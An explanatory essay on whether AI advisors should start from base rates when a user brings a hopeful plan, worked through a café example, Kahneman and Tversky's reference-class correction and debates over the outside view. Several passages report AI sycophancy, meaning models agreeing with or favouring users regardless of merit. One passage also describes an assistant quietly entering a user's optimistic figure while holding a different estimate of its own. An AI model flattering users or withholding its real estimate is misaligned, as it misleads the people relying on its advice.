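# Should AI Advisors Default to Base Rates When Users Bring Hopeful Plans?

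## What it means for an AI advisor to start from base rates

About half of American adults now use AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, according to a Pew survey that TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reported. Some of them bring the assistant their own plans, such as opening a business, finishing a book or moving to another country. Other people have usually tried something similar, and sometimes someone has measured how often they succeeded. The share of those attempts that succeeded is a base rate. Should an assistant start from the base rate, and should it mention the figure when the user hasn't asked?

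Suppose a user with a steady job wants to put $60,000 of savings into a café and asks an assistant to help write the business plan. The user expects the café to break even within six months, meaning that its monthly revenue will cover its monthly costs by then. The user doesn't ask whether the café is a good idea. Suppose also that most new cafés take longer than six months to break even. The plan is hopeful in the sense that the user wants it to succeed and rates its chances higher than the record of similar plans suggests.

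### Two ways to forecast the café

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information a forecaster may have. Singular information is evidence about the case itself, while distributional information, or base-rate data, is knowledge of how similar cases turned out. In their example of forecasting a new novel's sales, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the usual sales of novels are distributional. For the café, the rent, menu and number of people who walk past the door are singular, and the record of other new cafés is distributional.

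A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a group of similar cases, called the reference class. It doesn't take into account anything particular to the case at hand. If 30 out of 100 comparable cafés broke even within six months (an invented figure), the base rate is 30% and those 100 cafés are the reference class.

A base rate depends on which cases count as comparable. For a planned café, the class could be all new businesses, all new places that serve food, or independent cafés opened by first-time owners in towns of similar size. Kahneman and Tversky noted that a broad class gives a better estimate of how outcomes are spread but may include cases too different to compare, while a narrow class contains more similar cases but may have too few to show the full range. An assistant that starts from a base rate has already chosen a class, even if it doesn't mention the choice.

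The outside view is a forecast based on the results of a reference class, while the inside view is a forecast based on the plan's own steps, resources and obstacles. The café owner almost certainly arrived at six months by taking the inside view, estimating the weeks of building work, the number of customers a day and the profit on a cup of coffee.

The inside view misleads partly because small risks add up. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that a building goes up on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or freak weather, and that at least one disturbance may be quite likely even when each is unlikely. Say the café needs six things to go to schedule: the lease, the permits, the builders, the equipment, the staff and the first regular customers. If each has an independent 90% chance, the chance of all six is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%. A planner who checks the items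 one at a time will find nothing wrong with any of them. Kahneman and Tversky argued that adding a margin for delay seldom fixes the estimate, because the padded figure stays too close to the planner's original number. They recommended asking instead, "how long do such projects usually last?"

They called the resulting error the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own project to go better than similar past projects, even when one knows how those went. Wishful thinking explains some of this error but not all of it, since the two psychologists noted that people often underestimate time and cost even when they are penalized for it.

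Kahneman returned to the subject with Dan Lovallo in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), which traces overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view. The paper also describes the opposite error, in which people who treat each problem as unique become too cautious about risks that would look tolerable as one of many. The outside view can therefore encourage risk-taking as well as discourage it, although this offers the café owner little comfort, because few people get to make many bets of $60,000.

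Calibration is one measure of the quality of an assistant's answers. An assistant is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 70% of the plans it gives a 70% chance work out. But a well-calibrated assistant may not distinguish strong plans from weak ones. An assistant that told every café owner in the invented class above "30%" would be perfectly calibrated across that class, even though it gave the best-prepared and worst-prepared owners the same answer.

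Sycophancy is agreement or praise based on what the user wants to hear rather than the merits of the case. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives the example of an assistant agreeing that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations it examined.

Sycophancy and the planning fallacy are different faults, though both could produce the same "six months looks achievable". An assistant could reach six months without flattering the user, by adding up the steps the user listed. One rough check would be to describe the same café as a competitor's. If the estimate gets worse, the assistant was flattering the user; if it stays at six months, the inside view is the more likely cause. The wording of a question can also bias the answer. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship*, a review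 of 112 studies by Lu, Zhao and Zheng (2026), gives the example of a founder who asks why a sleep app for students will succeed and gets a list of reasons for success that omits the weaknesses.

### Anchoring, volunteering and deciding

A default is what the assistant does when the user has not said how they want their plan treated. "Defaulting to base rates" can describe three different habits, and people who argue about it do not always mean the same one.

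An assistant may anchor its own estimate on the base rate. It starts from the reference class and moves away from it as far as the details of the plan justify. How far is that? Kahneman and Tversky held that the best prediction falls between the class average and the value that matches one's impression of the case, and that it should sit closer to the average the less predictable such outcomes are. As a formula:

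estimate = class average + r × (impression − class average)

Here r runs from 0, where impressions of a plan have no bearing on how it turns out, to 1, where they predict it perfectly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that cafés in the class take 18 months on average to break even, and that this café's details, taken at face value, point to 6. The estimate is then 18 months if r is 0, 12 if r is 0.5, and 6 if r is 1. Anchoring therefore still lets the particulars move the estimate a long way, but only to the extent that they predict outcomes.

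Anchoring concerns only the assistant's estimate, which the user may never see. Volunteering goes further by telling the user the figure unasked, as in "Before we write this, you should know that most new cafés take more than a year to break even."

AI assistants already often raise considerations that users haven't mentioned. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) describes a study in which 1,000 people wrote requests for financial advice and researchers gave those requests to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Only 6% of the people mentioned liquidity, which is how quickly they could get cash, but 83% of the answers did. Someone about to put $60,000 into a café should think about liquidity. But a reminder to keep some cash in reserve is much easier to hear than the odds of failure, and the study doesn't show how often assistants volunteer those odds.

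The most demanding habit is using the base rate to decide what to recommend. An assistant with this habit would advise a user who wants to open a café to keep their job, because most cafés miss the target.

An advisor can anchor its forecast on the base rate without letting the base rate decide its advice. A forecast gives the chance that the café breaks even by a certain date. The decision to open it also depends on what the user stands to lose, what the café is worth to them, and whether they could get their old job back. Two people might have the same plan and the same 30% chance, but one has other savings and an employer willing to hold their job for a year, while the other would be spending their retirement money. An honest advisor could give both the same forecast and still advise the first to open the café and the second not to.

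An assistant might volunteer a base rate without anchoring on it. For example, it might open with a stock warning that many cafés struggle, then build the whole plan on break-even in month six. The warning discourages the user without correcting the plan. An assistant might also anchor without volunteering, so that it estimates 12 months to break-even but enters 6 in the spreadsheet without mentioning its own estimate. Whether that is tactful or somewhat dishonest depends largely on what the user asked for.

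### What the user is asking for

The café owner might want a forecast ("When will it break even?"), advice on whether to go ahead ("Should I do this?"), or help carrying out the plan ("Help me write the business plan"). An owner who says "I'm handing in my notice on Monday and I'm terrified" most likely wants encouragement.

Research on advice between people makes similar distinctions. Dalal and Bonaccio (2010), in *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?*, complained that the literature had defined advice too narrowly, as a recommendation of which option to choose. They added recommendations against an option, information about the options and guidance on how to decide, and also studied social support. A base rate is information about an option. According to a summary of the study in *The Psychologist*, decision-makers generally wanted this type of advice, and welcomed "Go for option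 X" only in particular circumstances, such as when they had expressly asked an expert for a recommendation.

The study offers limited support for giving the figure and withholding the verdict, because it concerned people who had not yet decided. The café owner may regard the decision as made and want help with the paperwork.

Users do ask AI advisors for forecasts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* (2026) counted nearly 3 million messages a day about pay and earnings from American users. Of the messages it sorted by type, 18.4% concerned running a business. OpenAI suggests that for many small ventures, the question that matters is "what could I realistically clear after costs and variable demand?" A user who asks this is effectively asking for the outside view, and an assistant that responds with encouragement instead fails to answer the question.

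*Main Street Entrepreneurship, Powered by ChatGPT* (Wadman, 2026), an OpenAI analysis, categorizes how people planning a business used ChatGPT. Marketing and branding each accounted for 15% of uses, product and software development for 13%, legal questions for 10%, and working out and testing the business idea itself for 6%. If assistants gave odds only on request, many founders would probably never hear any.

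How much that matters depends on the task. An assistant can design a logo for the café without any view on when it will make money, but a business plan includes the month in which the café breaks even, so the assistant has to estimate that date or accept the user's. The owner may then show the plan to a bank. Lu and colleagues report that AI helps small-business owners put their ideas into business language, which lowers a barrier to raising money. They also warn that polished prose can make an overstated projection convincing. An owner who asked only for help with the writing would then have a six-month forecast that looks more authoritative but that no one has examined.

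### How often this comes up

The best figures on how many people seek guidance from an assistant come from Anthropic, which sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after counting each user once. An automatic classifier marked a conversation as personal guidance if the person asked what they should do in their own life. About 6% of the conversations qualified, or nearly 38,000. Of these, 26% concerned work and careers and 11% concerned personal finance. These two groups total roughly 14,000 conversations, a little over 2% of the 639,000.

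Claude's users don't represent the general public. More importantly, the definition would probably exclude the café owner, who never asks "Should I?" Counting only requests for guidance misses users who bring a hopeful plan but ask for help with a task.

Wadman's analysis includes some of those. Wadman estimated that at least 4 million people in the United States used ChatGPT in March 2026 to plan, start, run or grow a business. About 29% of them had yet to start, according to OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026), and Wadman found that 9% of these prospective founders had a restaurant, café or other hospitality venue in mind. That is roughly 100,000 people in a single month, which makes the café an ordinary case.

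An AI advisor's response to a plan may affect what the user does. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial at the UK AI Security Institute in which 2,302 people talked with GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, for 20 minutes. Some discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The figure was lower for career advice, at 64.8%, but stayed above 60% even for high-stakes advice.

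These are people's own reports, and well over half of the control group said they had followed a chatbot's advice about their hobbies, which suggests that some were being agreeable. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied what people did with money. Participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI advisor, another person or nobody. They rated the AI more trustworthy, more convincing and more sycophantic than the human advisors, yet donations did not differ between the groups. Giving to charity is very different from leaving a job, and neither experiment tested discouraging odds. Still, it would be rash to assume either that a café owner will obey an assistant or that its reply makes no difference.

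### Four positions

There are four main views of how the assistant should respond to the café plan. The first is that it should start from base rates, because the record of similar attempts is the best first estimate and hopeful planners seldom consult it unprompted. The second is that it should start from the particular plan, because an average over loosely similar cafés leaves out information about this owner, street and lease. The third is that "six months" is a commitment rather than a prediction, so answering it with odds misunderstands it. The fourth is that the user is entitled to choose between getting a forecast and getting only the business plan.

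## The case for starting from base rates

In the 1970s, decades before AI assistants, Kahneman and Tversky advised experts to start their forecasts from base rates. Part of the idea came from a textbook project of Kahneman's, which took about four times as long as the team expected.

### The committee that knew its own odds

Kahneman recalled in the book excerpt *Daniel Kahneman* that he assembled a team to write a high-school course on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. He asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

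Seymour Fox, a member of the team, was an expert in curriculum development, and his estimate was in the same range as everyone else's. Kahneman then asked him how other teams had done from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated their own team slightly below average. The team took eight more years to finish the book. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and no one ever used the book.

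Kahneman called the accuracy of this forecast "surely a fluke" and said it shouldn't count as evidence for the outside view. Fox's figures also came from memory, not a survey. But the story shows how someone can know a base rate and not use it. Fox remembered how other teams had done and still guessed about two years, because he didn't connect their record to his own project until someone asked. If an expert can overlook a record he knows, a first-time café owner who has never seen the record for cafés is unlikely to bring it up. This is a good reason for an assistant to consult the base rate by default.

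The team debated for a few minutes and then carried on, although Kahneman later thought they should have quit that day. They had already put in a year of work, so they had more to abandon than a café owner who hasn't yet signed a lease.

According to *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, people who treat each problem as unique make overly optimistic forecasts but are also too cautious about single risks. An article in McKinsey Quarterly points out that these two errors don't always cancel, which weakens the case for leaving a user's optimism alone because it might push a timid person into a bet worth taking. Most people want a possible gain of $2,000 to $2,500 before they will risk losing $1,000 on a coin toss, but nothing guarantees that their optimism is just large enough to offset this caution. Someone who is about to resign has probably overcome it already.

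### From six months to fourteen

Kahneman and Tversky designed their correction for a conversation between an expert, who knows the case, and an analyst, who helps the expert make good use of that knowledge. An assistant working on the café plan is roughly in the analyst's position. The procedure has five steps, shown here with invented figures for the café:

1. Choose a reference class whose results someone knows or can estimate, such as independent cafés with first-time owners. (The choice can change the answer a great deal, and critics of base rates make much of this.)
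2. Estimate how results in that class are distributed, starting with the average. Suppose, as before, that it is 18 months to break even.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the case. The owner's is 6 months.
4. Judge how well estimates of this kind predict results. The measure is r, the correlation between the two. Suppose it is 0.3.
5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average, by an amount that depends on r.

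The last step uses the formula from the previous section, with the intuitive estimate as the impression. For the café, it gives 18 + 0.3 × (6 − 18) = 14.4 months.

The difference could determine whether the owner runs out of money. Suppose the owner spends $40,000 of the $60,000 on opening, and the café then loses an average of $3,000 a month until it breaks even. The remaining $20,000 would cover six months of losses ($18,000) but not 14.4 months (about $43,000).

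Most of the argument is about r, and few people could readily say what it is for café plans. Kahneman and Tversky suggested a shortcut for cases without good records. The forecaster estimates how often they would correctly pick the more successful of two plans. If that share is p, 2p − 1 is a crude estimate of r. In their example, a publisher who can pick the better-selling of two manuscripts 80% of the time has an r of about 0.6. If books of that type sell 4,000 copies on average and the publisher's intuitive estimate for one is 12,000, the corrected estimate is 8,800. The café's r of 0.3 corresponds to picking correctly 65% of the time.

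Someone who thinks a plan's details should count for more is therefore claiming that r is higher. With an r of 0.6, the café's estimate would fall to 10.8 months. But Kahneman and Tversky warned that people tend to set r too high, partly because they remember the striking cases in which a strong first impression proved right.

The first step can also fail when past cases look too different to compare. In that case, they suggested comparing a different quantity. The costs of development projects in different technologies may have little in common, but it may still be possible to compare how far the projects ran over budget. For an unusual café, the assistant could ask how far new owners generally run past their own target dates.

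A single figure such as 14.4 months also looks more exact than it is. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range of likely results for one case is √(1 − r²) times as wide as the range for the whole class. With an r of 0.3, knowing everything in the owner's plan would narrow the range of likely dates by only about 5%. The forecast should therefore be a wide range around 14 months, which may well still include six months.

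One objection is that this method almost never predicts an exceptional success. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this but argued that a fallible forecaster can spot a few exceptions only by wrongly labelling many ordinary cases as exceptional. An assistant that advises thousands of café owners would have to wrongly predict "six months" for many of them in order to be right about the few who manage it.

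The procedure also leaves the final estimate to the expert who knows the case. Kahneman and Tversky wanted the analyst to explain the calculation to the expert, who could then keep the original figure, adopt the corrected one or choose something in between. They offered the procedure as a suggestion for better practice and admitted that no one had systematically evaluated it. Later research examined whether such corrections work on real projects.

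### The same idea with probabilities

The café owner may want to know the chance of breaking even within six months, rather than the likely date. The calculation is easiest with odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A 50% chance is even odds, or 1 to 1, and a 30% chance is 3 to 7. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, then takes this form:

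new odds = starting odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the plan succeeds ÷ chance of seeing it if the plan fails)

Suppose a plan starts at even odds of success, and the assistant learns something twice as likely to be true of plans that succeed as of plans that fail. The new odds are 2 to 1, or a 67% chance of success.

If the base rate is 30%, as in the invented class of 100 cafés, the same evidence moves the odds from 3:7 to 6:7, a probability of about 46%. An advisor who skipped the base rate and started from even odds would put the probability about 20 percentage points too high.

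The base rate is only a starting estimate, and strong evidence can change it a lot. Raising the estimate from 30% to 90% would take evidence 21 times as likely among successes as among failures. A café's signed contract to supply a nearby hospital might be that strong, but a well-written business plan is not, because owners of failed cafés wrote them too.

Kahneman and Tversky distinguished base-rate data from a Bayesian "prior", which depends on the order in which information arrives. Information counts as base-rate data regardless of when the forecaster learns it. An assistant can therefore hear about the café first, look up the record of similar cafés afterwards, and still start its calculation from that record, but it must avoid counting the same fact twice. If the reference class contains only cafés with a good location, this café's good location is no further reason for optimism.

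### Hearing only one side

All of this applies to any forecaster. An AI advisor has the further problem that nearly everything it knows about the plan comes from the person who wants the plan to work.

Executives face a similar problem when they rely on the team that wrote a proposal. Kahneman and Lovallo warned them that a team in love with its recommendation may subconsciously dismiss evidence against it, and advised them to examine how the team reached the recommendation as well as the recommendation itself. An assistant can rarely examine how a user arrived at a plan, since it sees only what the user types.

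Knowing an account is one-sided doesn't seem to be enough to correct for it. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, had students read about six legal cases and guess how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. The jurors had read both sides' arguments. Some of the students read only one side's arguments, and the instructions repeatedly reminded them of this. Those who had read only the plaintiff's arguments guessed 12.3 jurors on average, and those who had read only the defendant's guessed 9.5. The arguments added no facts to the background summary everyone had received. The students who read one side were also slightly more confident than those who read both, though their guesses were no more accurate overall.

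In a later experiment, Brenner and colleagues asked half the students, before they guessed, whether they expected the missing side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. This question reduced the gap between the guesses of students who had read the plaintiff's arguments and those who had read the defendant's from 7.1 jurors to 2.7.

The record of other cafés is the closest thing a café plan has to an opposing lawyer's case, and asking for it may work like the question about the missing side. But this is an analogy, and the experiment tested students with no stake in the cases, not AI models.

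There is some evidence that AI models have a similar weakness. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of guidance conversations where the person pushed back against Claude, compared with 9% of those without pushback. The company suggested that pushback, combined with hearing only one side of a story, makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) found that two older models, GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, tended to favour the user's side of a dispute even when they had both sides in full. They wrote 60 disputes, over matters such as a roommate's cleaning habits, and switched which party's account was labelled "my side". Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it lean against the user instead.

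That last result matters here because the obvious alternative to using base rates is telling the model to be tough on the user's plan. That instruction doesn't specify how tough to be. A base rate is a number that stays the same whether the café belongs to the user or to a competitor. Christian and Mazor had more success with a loosely similar remedy. They showed each model the verdict of a copy that didn't know which side was the user's. The models mostly accepted that verdict, but more readily when it favoured the user.

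One-sided information can still be accurate, however. The owner has walked down the street, met the landlord and read the lease, and the assistant has done none of these. The argument supports discounting claims that a hopeful owner would make in any case, such as "all my friends love the idea". It gives much less reason to discount the rent, which the owner can copy from the lease.

### Knowing more past cases

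An AI advisor may also know about far more cafés than the owner does. Few first-time owners have seen the accounts of even ten, while an assistant can search for industry surveys and draw on whatever its training data contained. Fox supplied the curriculum committee with this sort of knowledge, but most people planning a café don't know anyone who could do the same for them.

There are signs that assistants can judge business plans sensibly. Lu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Csaszar and colleagues in which AI ratings of startup plans correlated with those of experienced investors. But experienced investors can be wrong. Lu and colleagues also warn that an AI evaluation can look more rigorous than it is because it comes with tables, references and a confident tone.

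*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by having 12 models forecast 230 events from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on public events. It scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is lower when the probabilities are closer to what happened. Tools for searching and reading past news improved all 12 models' scores, but the best model still scored 0.546, compared with 0.498 for the market's own prices.

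Access to evidence clearly helps, but the researchers kept only events with enough news coverage to support an informed forecast, and a planned café on a side street has none.

An assistant also has to turn the evidence it finds into a good probability. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by missing relevant information from errors made in converting information into a probability. Its training method improved one model's Brier score on the same set of events from 0.731 to 0.626, and the paper attributes the gain to reductions in both errors. An assistant could likewise find the correct 18-month average but set r too high, or do the arithmetic correctly on an average it only partly remembered from a blog post.

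The claim that assistants know more cases is therefore a reason for them to look up the record and name its source, but it doesn't justify giving a figure like "18 months" without one. An unsourced base rate may do more harm than an unsourced opinion, because the user is more likely to mistake it for a fact.

### Leaving the figure out

People who favour volunteering the base rate argue that an assistant misleads the owner if it enters the owner's estimate of 6 months into the spreadsheet without mentioning its own estimate of 14. The assistant has said nothing false, but the owner could reasonably assume that an assistant capable of building the spreadsheet would have mentioned a problem with its most important number.

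Common tests for sycophancy could easily miss an assistant that quietly filled in the spreadsheet, because it would not have praised anything or backed down. According to a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, Anthropic's classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, hold its position, keep praise in proportion and "speak frankly regardless of what a person wants to hear".

A plan to open a café involves hundreds of relevant facts, and an advisor who leaves most of them out isn't deceiving anyone. Leaving out the base rate misleads the owner only if they would draw a false conclusion without it, and some owners already know the odds.

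Users may already have adjusted their estimates for base rates. Suppose an owner first guessed 6 months, then used the formula to correct that to 14.4 before asking the assistant. If the assistant mistook 14.4 for a raw guess and applied the formula again, it would get 16.9 months, which is too pessimistic by the formula's own standard.

Kahneman and Tversky expected experts to object that they had already made the correction, and proposed two questions to check. For the café, the assistant would ask what share of café plans would impress the owner more than this one, and what share of cafés break even sooner than the owner expects this one to. If the owner answers "one in ten" to both, the estimate matches the owner's impression of the plan, with no allowance for uncertainty. If the answers are one in ten and one in three, the owner has already made some allowance.

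An owner may also know the odds and accept them. Lovallo and Kahneman write that economists would explain the high failure rate of major business initiatives as the result of rational gambles, in which a few large successes outweigh many failures. Lovallo and Kahneman instead blame biased forecasts and pressure within organizations. The economists' explanation fits a company with many projects better than a person putting their savings into one café, but an owner who has thought the gamble through doesn't need a warning about the odds.

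The assistant can usually find out whether an owner knows the base rate by asking, "Do you know how long cafés like this tend to take?" An owner who has no idea should hear the figure before sending the spreadsheet to the bank. Another might reply, "About a year and a half, but I'm taking over a place that already has regulars." That owner doesn't need to be told the base rate and has given the assistant a good reason to depart from it.

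## The case for starting from the particular plan

The invented 18-month average describes cafés that open with no customers, but this owner is taking over a café with regulars. Cafés that change hands may do better, because the customers are already there, or worse, if people mostly sell cafés that lose money. Here and in many other cases, an assistant has to decide which record applies before it can start from a base rate, and it can only decide by looking at the plan. People who want it to start from the particular plan argue that most of the forecasting happens at this step.

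### One café, many classes

The logician John Venn described the problem in the nineteenth century, in *The Logic of Chance*, using statistics he admitted were fanciful. In his example, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. An Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, so one figure is a reason for him to move there and the other is a reason not to.

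Every case belongs to countless classes with different base rates, and the rates don't show which class to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *By what metric do you judge a reference class*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the writer complained that people can almost always pick a class that gives the result they want.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This advice is sensible, and would rule out "all new businesses" if good figures existed for cafés. But it doesn't help Venn's patient, because neither of the patient's classes contains the other and nobody has figures for the overlap. A first-time owner with a site beside a hospital could be in the same position.

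In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that treating a probability as a personal degree of belief rather than a frequency does not solve the reference class problem. On his account, the theories of probability that avoid the problem do so by giving no guidance on what to believe. Hájek preferred to treat probabilities as conditional from the start, so that the café's chance of success depends on how it is described. This improves the theory, but the owner still has to decide which description to act on.

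### How far the answer moves

How much this matters depends on how far apart the rates are. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracked private-sector businesses that opened in March 2013 and found that 79.6% were still open after one year, 50.6% after five and 34.7% after ten. According to Axios' *Indiana startups survive longer than average* (2025), 51.6% of businesses that opened in March 2019 were still open five years later. The five-year rate hardly changed, even though the later group went through the pandemic.

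Restaurants fail less often in their first year than their reputation suggests. A 2003 television advertisement claimed that nine out of ten fail in that time. *Only the Bad Die Young* (Luo and Stark, 2014) checked the claim against records of 81,000 independent full-service restaurants in eight western states between 1992 and 2011. About 17% failed in their first year, compared with 19% of other service businesses.

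The table compares several classes that might include the café. The figures in the first three rows come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the rest come from Luo and Stark.

| Reference class | Open after one year | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| All private-sector businesses opened in March 2013 | 79.6% | 55.3% open after four years |
| Accommodation and food services, opened in March 2013 | 82.5% | 60.3% open after four years |
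| Leisure and hospitality, new single-site firms only (older data) | not given | 44% open after four years |
| Independent full-service restaurants | 83% | half closed within 4.5 years |
| The same, starting with five or fewer employees | not given | half closed within 3.75 years |
| Independent limited-service restaurants | 81% | half closed within 3.75 years |
| The same, starting with five or fewer employees | not given | half closed within 3 years |

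The choice of reference class barely matters for the first year, because every survival figure is between 79% and 83%. By the third year it matters more. The 2013 figures put three-year survival in accommodation and food services at 65.6%, but only about half of the small limited-service restaurants lasted that long. An assistant could therefore tell the same owner that two thirds of similar businesses survive three years, or that half do, and cite a respectable source either way.

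Some of that gap comes from what each source counts. The older hospitality figure covers only completely new firms with a single site, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics found the sector slightly below average among them. The 2013 figures count places of business, and there the food and accommodation sector is above average. New branches of established chains probably explain part of the difference, since Luo and Stark note that businesses with several sites survive longer. The lower figures are older but match an independent café better.

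Other counts differ far more. Datassential's *Restaurant failure rate*, from a company that sells data to the food industry, puts first-year failures at 0.9% in 2025. The company looks for closures by searching online review sites, so it could miss places that closed before anyone reviewed them. In Britain, the government's *Business insolvency demography 2015 to 2025* gives accommodation and food the highest insolvency rate of any sector, at 268 per 10,000 businesses in 2025 compared with 116 overall. Many businesses close without entering insolvency, which is a legal process, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the American ones.

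No row in the table covers cafés alone. The rows also don't separate owners who have worked in the trade from those who haven't, because the data come from unemployment insurance records, which cover employees and their wages but not the owner's career. An experienced owner may well have better odds than a novice, but these sources don't measure the difference. They also leave out self-employed people with no staff, so a café that its owner runs alone wouldn't appear.

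### Which differences matter

The data can at least help narrow the choice. Luo and Stark found that service businesses started in recessions and in expansions had survival rates within two percentage points of each other over ten years, so an assistant can probably ignore the economic cycle when it picks a class. Size at opening made a larger difference. Of businesses that started with five or fewer employees, 21% survived past age 15, compared with 33% of those that started with 21 or more.

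That doesn't mean the café owner should hire 21 people. Larger startups probably have more capital, and $60,000 wouldn't pay 21 people for long. The same caution applies to location. Axios reports five-year survival of 53.4% in Indiana and 57.6% in West Virginia, but it would be odd to move a café from Indiana to West Virginia for that reason. A reference class can help predict an outcome without showing how to change it, and an owner who is still shaping a plan needs to know both.

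An AI company has one advantage over a single advisor, which is that its assistant makes forecasts for many people. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue that purely statistical tools can't solve the problem of finding one individual's probability, but can keep the problem small when many such predictions are made at once. For cafés, this suggests checking the assistant's forecasts within many overlapping groups, such as first-time owners and hospital sites, and correcting the assistant wherever they are wrong. But the company would have to learn how the cafés turned out, and users don't usually come back two years later to report.

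### Reference class tennis

Much of the argument about when to trust the outside view took place on internet forums, usually about the future of AI. The economist Robin Hanson had used past jumps in growth, from animal brains to human hunters, farming and industry, to project that the economy would double every week or two after the next one. Another forum member classed predictions of an AI-driven transformation with other beliefs that a new world is coming, and claimed that such beliefs had never been right. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, replied that he could just as easily class the transformation with the origin of life. He called this trading of reference classes "reference class tennis".

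Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works well in some cases. In his example, a student planned to finish three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early, but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. The student now plans to finish the next one 8 days early. Anyone would predict about one day, and would be right to ignore the student's reasons why this time is different, because the new assignment resembles the past ones as closely as they resemble each other. Yudkowsky objected that people used the method's success in such cases to justify applying it to questions with only a few past cases, all of different kinds.

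The café falls between the two. Tens of thousands of restaurants have opened and closed, far more than four, but they include steakhouses and sandwich counters. The closest equivalent to the student's record would be the owner's history of opening cafés, and a first-time owner doesn't have one.

He also objected to using the outside view to stop people from arguing. If the owner mentions the regulars and the assistant replies that everyone thinks their café is different, the discussion can't progress. The assistant could give the same reply whether the owner was right or wrong, so it isn't evidence either way.

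Hanson answered in the comments that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length and wasn't trying to end the discussion. He sees inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum, and thinks a forecast should be judged by how well grounded its concepts are. He had defended the outside view before, in *Beware the Inside View*, with a story about a 1,500-piece jigsaw. Several times he felt sure that he had tried every possible piece in a gap, and was tempted to conclude that many pieces were missing. He rejected that conclusion because so many missing pieces seemed unlikely, and in the end only one was missing.

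The jigsaw is a fair comparison for a planner who has checked every item on the café's schedule and found nothing wrong, but it's an easy case because nobody disputes what usually happens with jigsaws. Hanson closed the post by asking which outside views are valid, and critics of base rates want that question answered first. He was less demanding in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing-list post, where he argued that forecasts built from a plan's details go wrong so often that "even a crude outside view" usually beats them.

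### The hero license

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Hero Licensing* (2017), an imaginary conversation set in 2010, as he starts writing a Harry Potter fan novel. A critic called Pat Modesto asks about his chances of producing the most-reviewed Harry Potter story on a site with 500,000 of them. Pat discards 99% as bad or uninspired, leaving 5,000 serious competitors, and then generously places Yudkowsky in the top tenth of those. That gives him a 1 in 500 chance, which Pat cuts to 1 in 1,000 to allow for stories on other sites. Yudkowsky's own estimate is 10%, and the novel did later become the most-reviewed.

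This is weak evidence about forecasting. Yudkowsky wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, when he already knew the result, and people whose novels flopped have less reason to publish conversations about them. Even by his own estimate, he would have failed nine times out of ten. But the story shows how a series of reasonable-looking steps can hide the main question, which was whether this book would resemble the others on the site.

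Pat also tries multiplying the chances that several things go right: 80% for staying enthusiastic, 50% for writing fast enough, 25% for producing the story he has in mind and 50% for learning quickly. The product is 5%. Yudkowsky objects that the factors aren't independent, since an enthusiastic writer also writes faster, and that people fix things that go wrong. Both objections apply to the earlier calculation, which gave the café a 53% chance of staying on schedule by multiplying six steps at 90% each. If the same good builder makes several steps more likely to go well, the true figure is higher than 53%. Fixing problems helps less, because the forecast is about a date. An owner whose oven arrives late can rent another one, which may save the café even if it still misses its six-month deadline.

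Yudkowsky calls Pat's demand for credentials asking to see a "hero license". An assistant that asks "Have you ever run a café?" could be making the same demand or asking for the most useful fact about the plan, depending on whether the answer helps predict how the plan will turn out. Someone who has never held a management title but knows what it costs to make a flat white may be better prepared than someone with a hospitality diploma.

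### A label for many methods

An assistant might tell the owner that "on the outside view, this probably won't work" without having any reference class in mind. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, Daniel Kokotajlo listed things that people around him called the outside view, including extrapolating trends, deferring to experts or markets, marking down ideas for sounding weird, and adjusting for biases by gut feeling. His rough impression was that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class.

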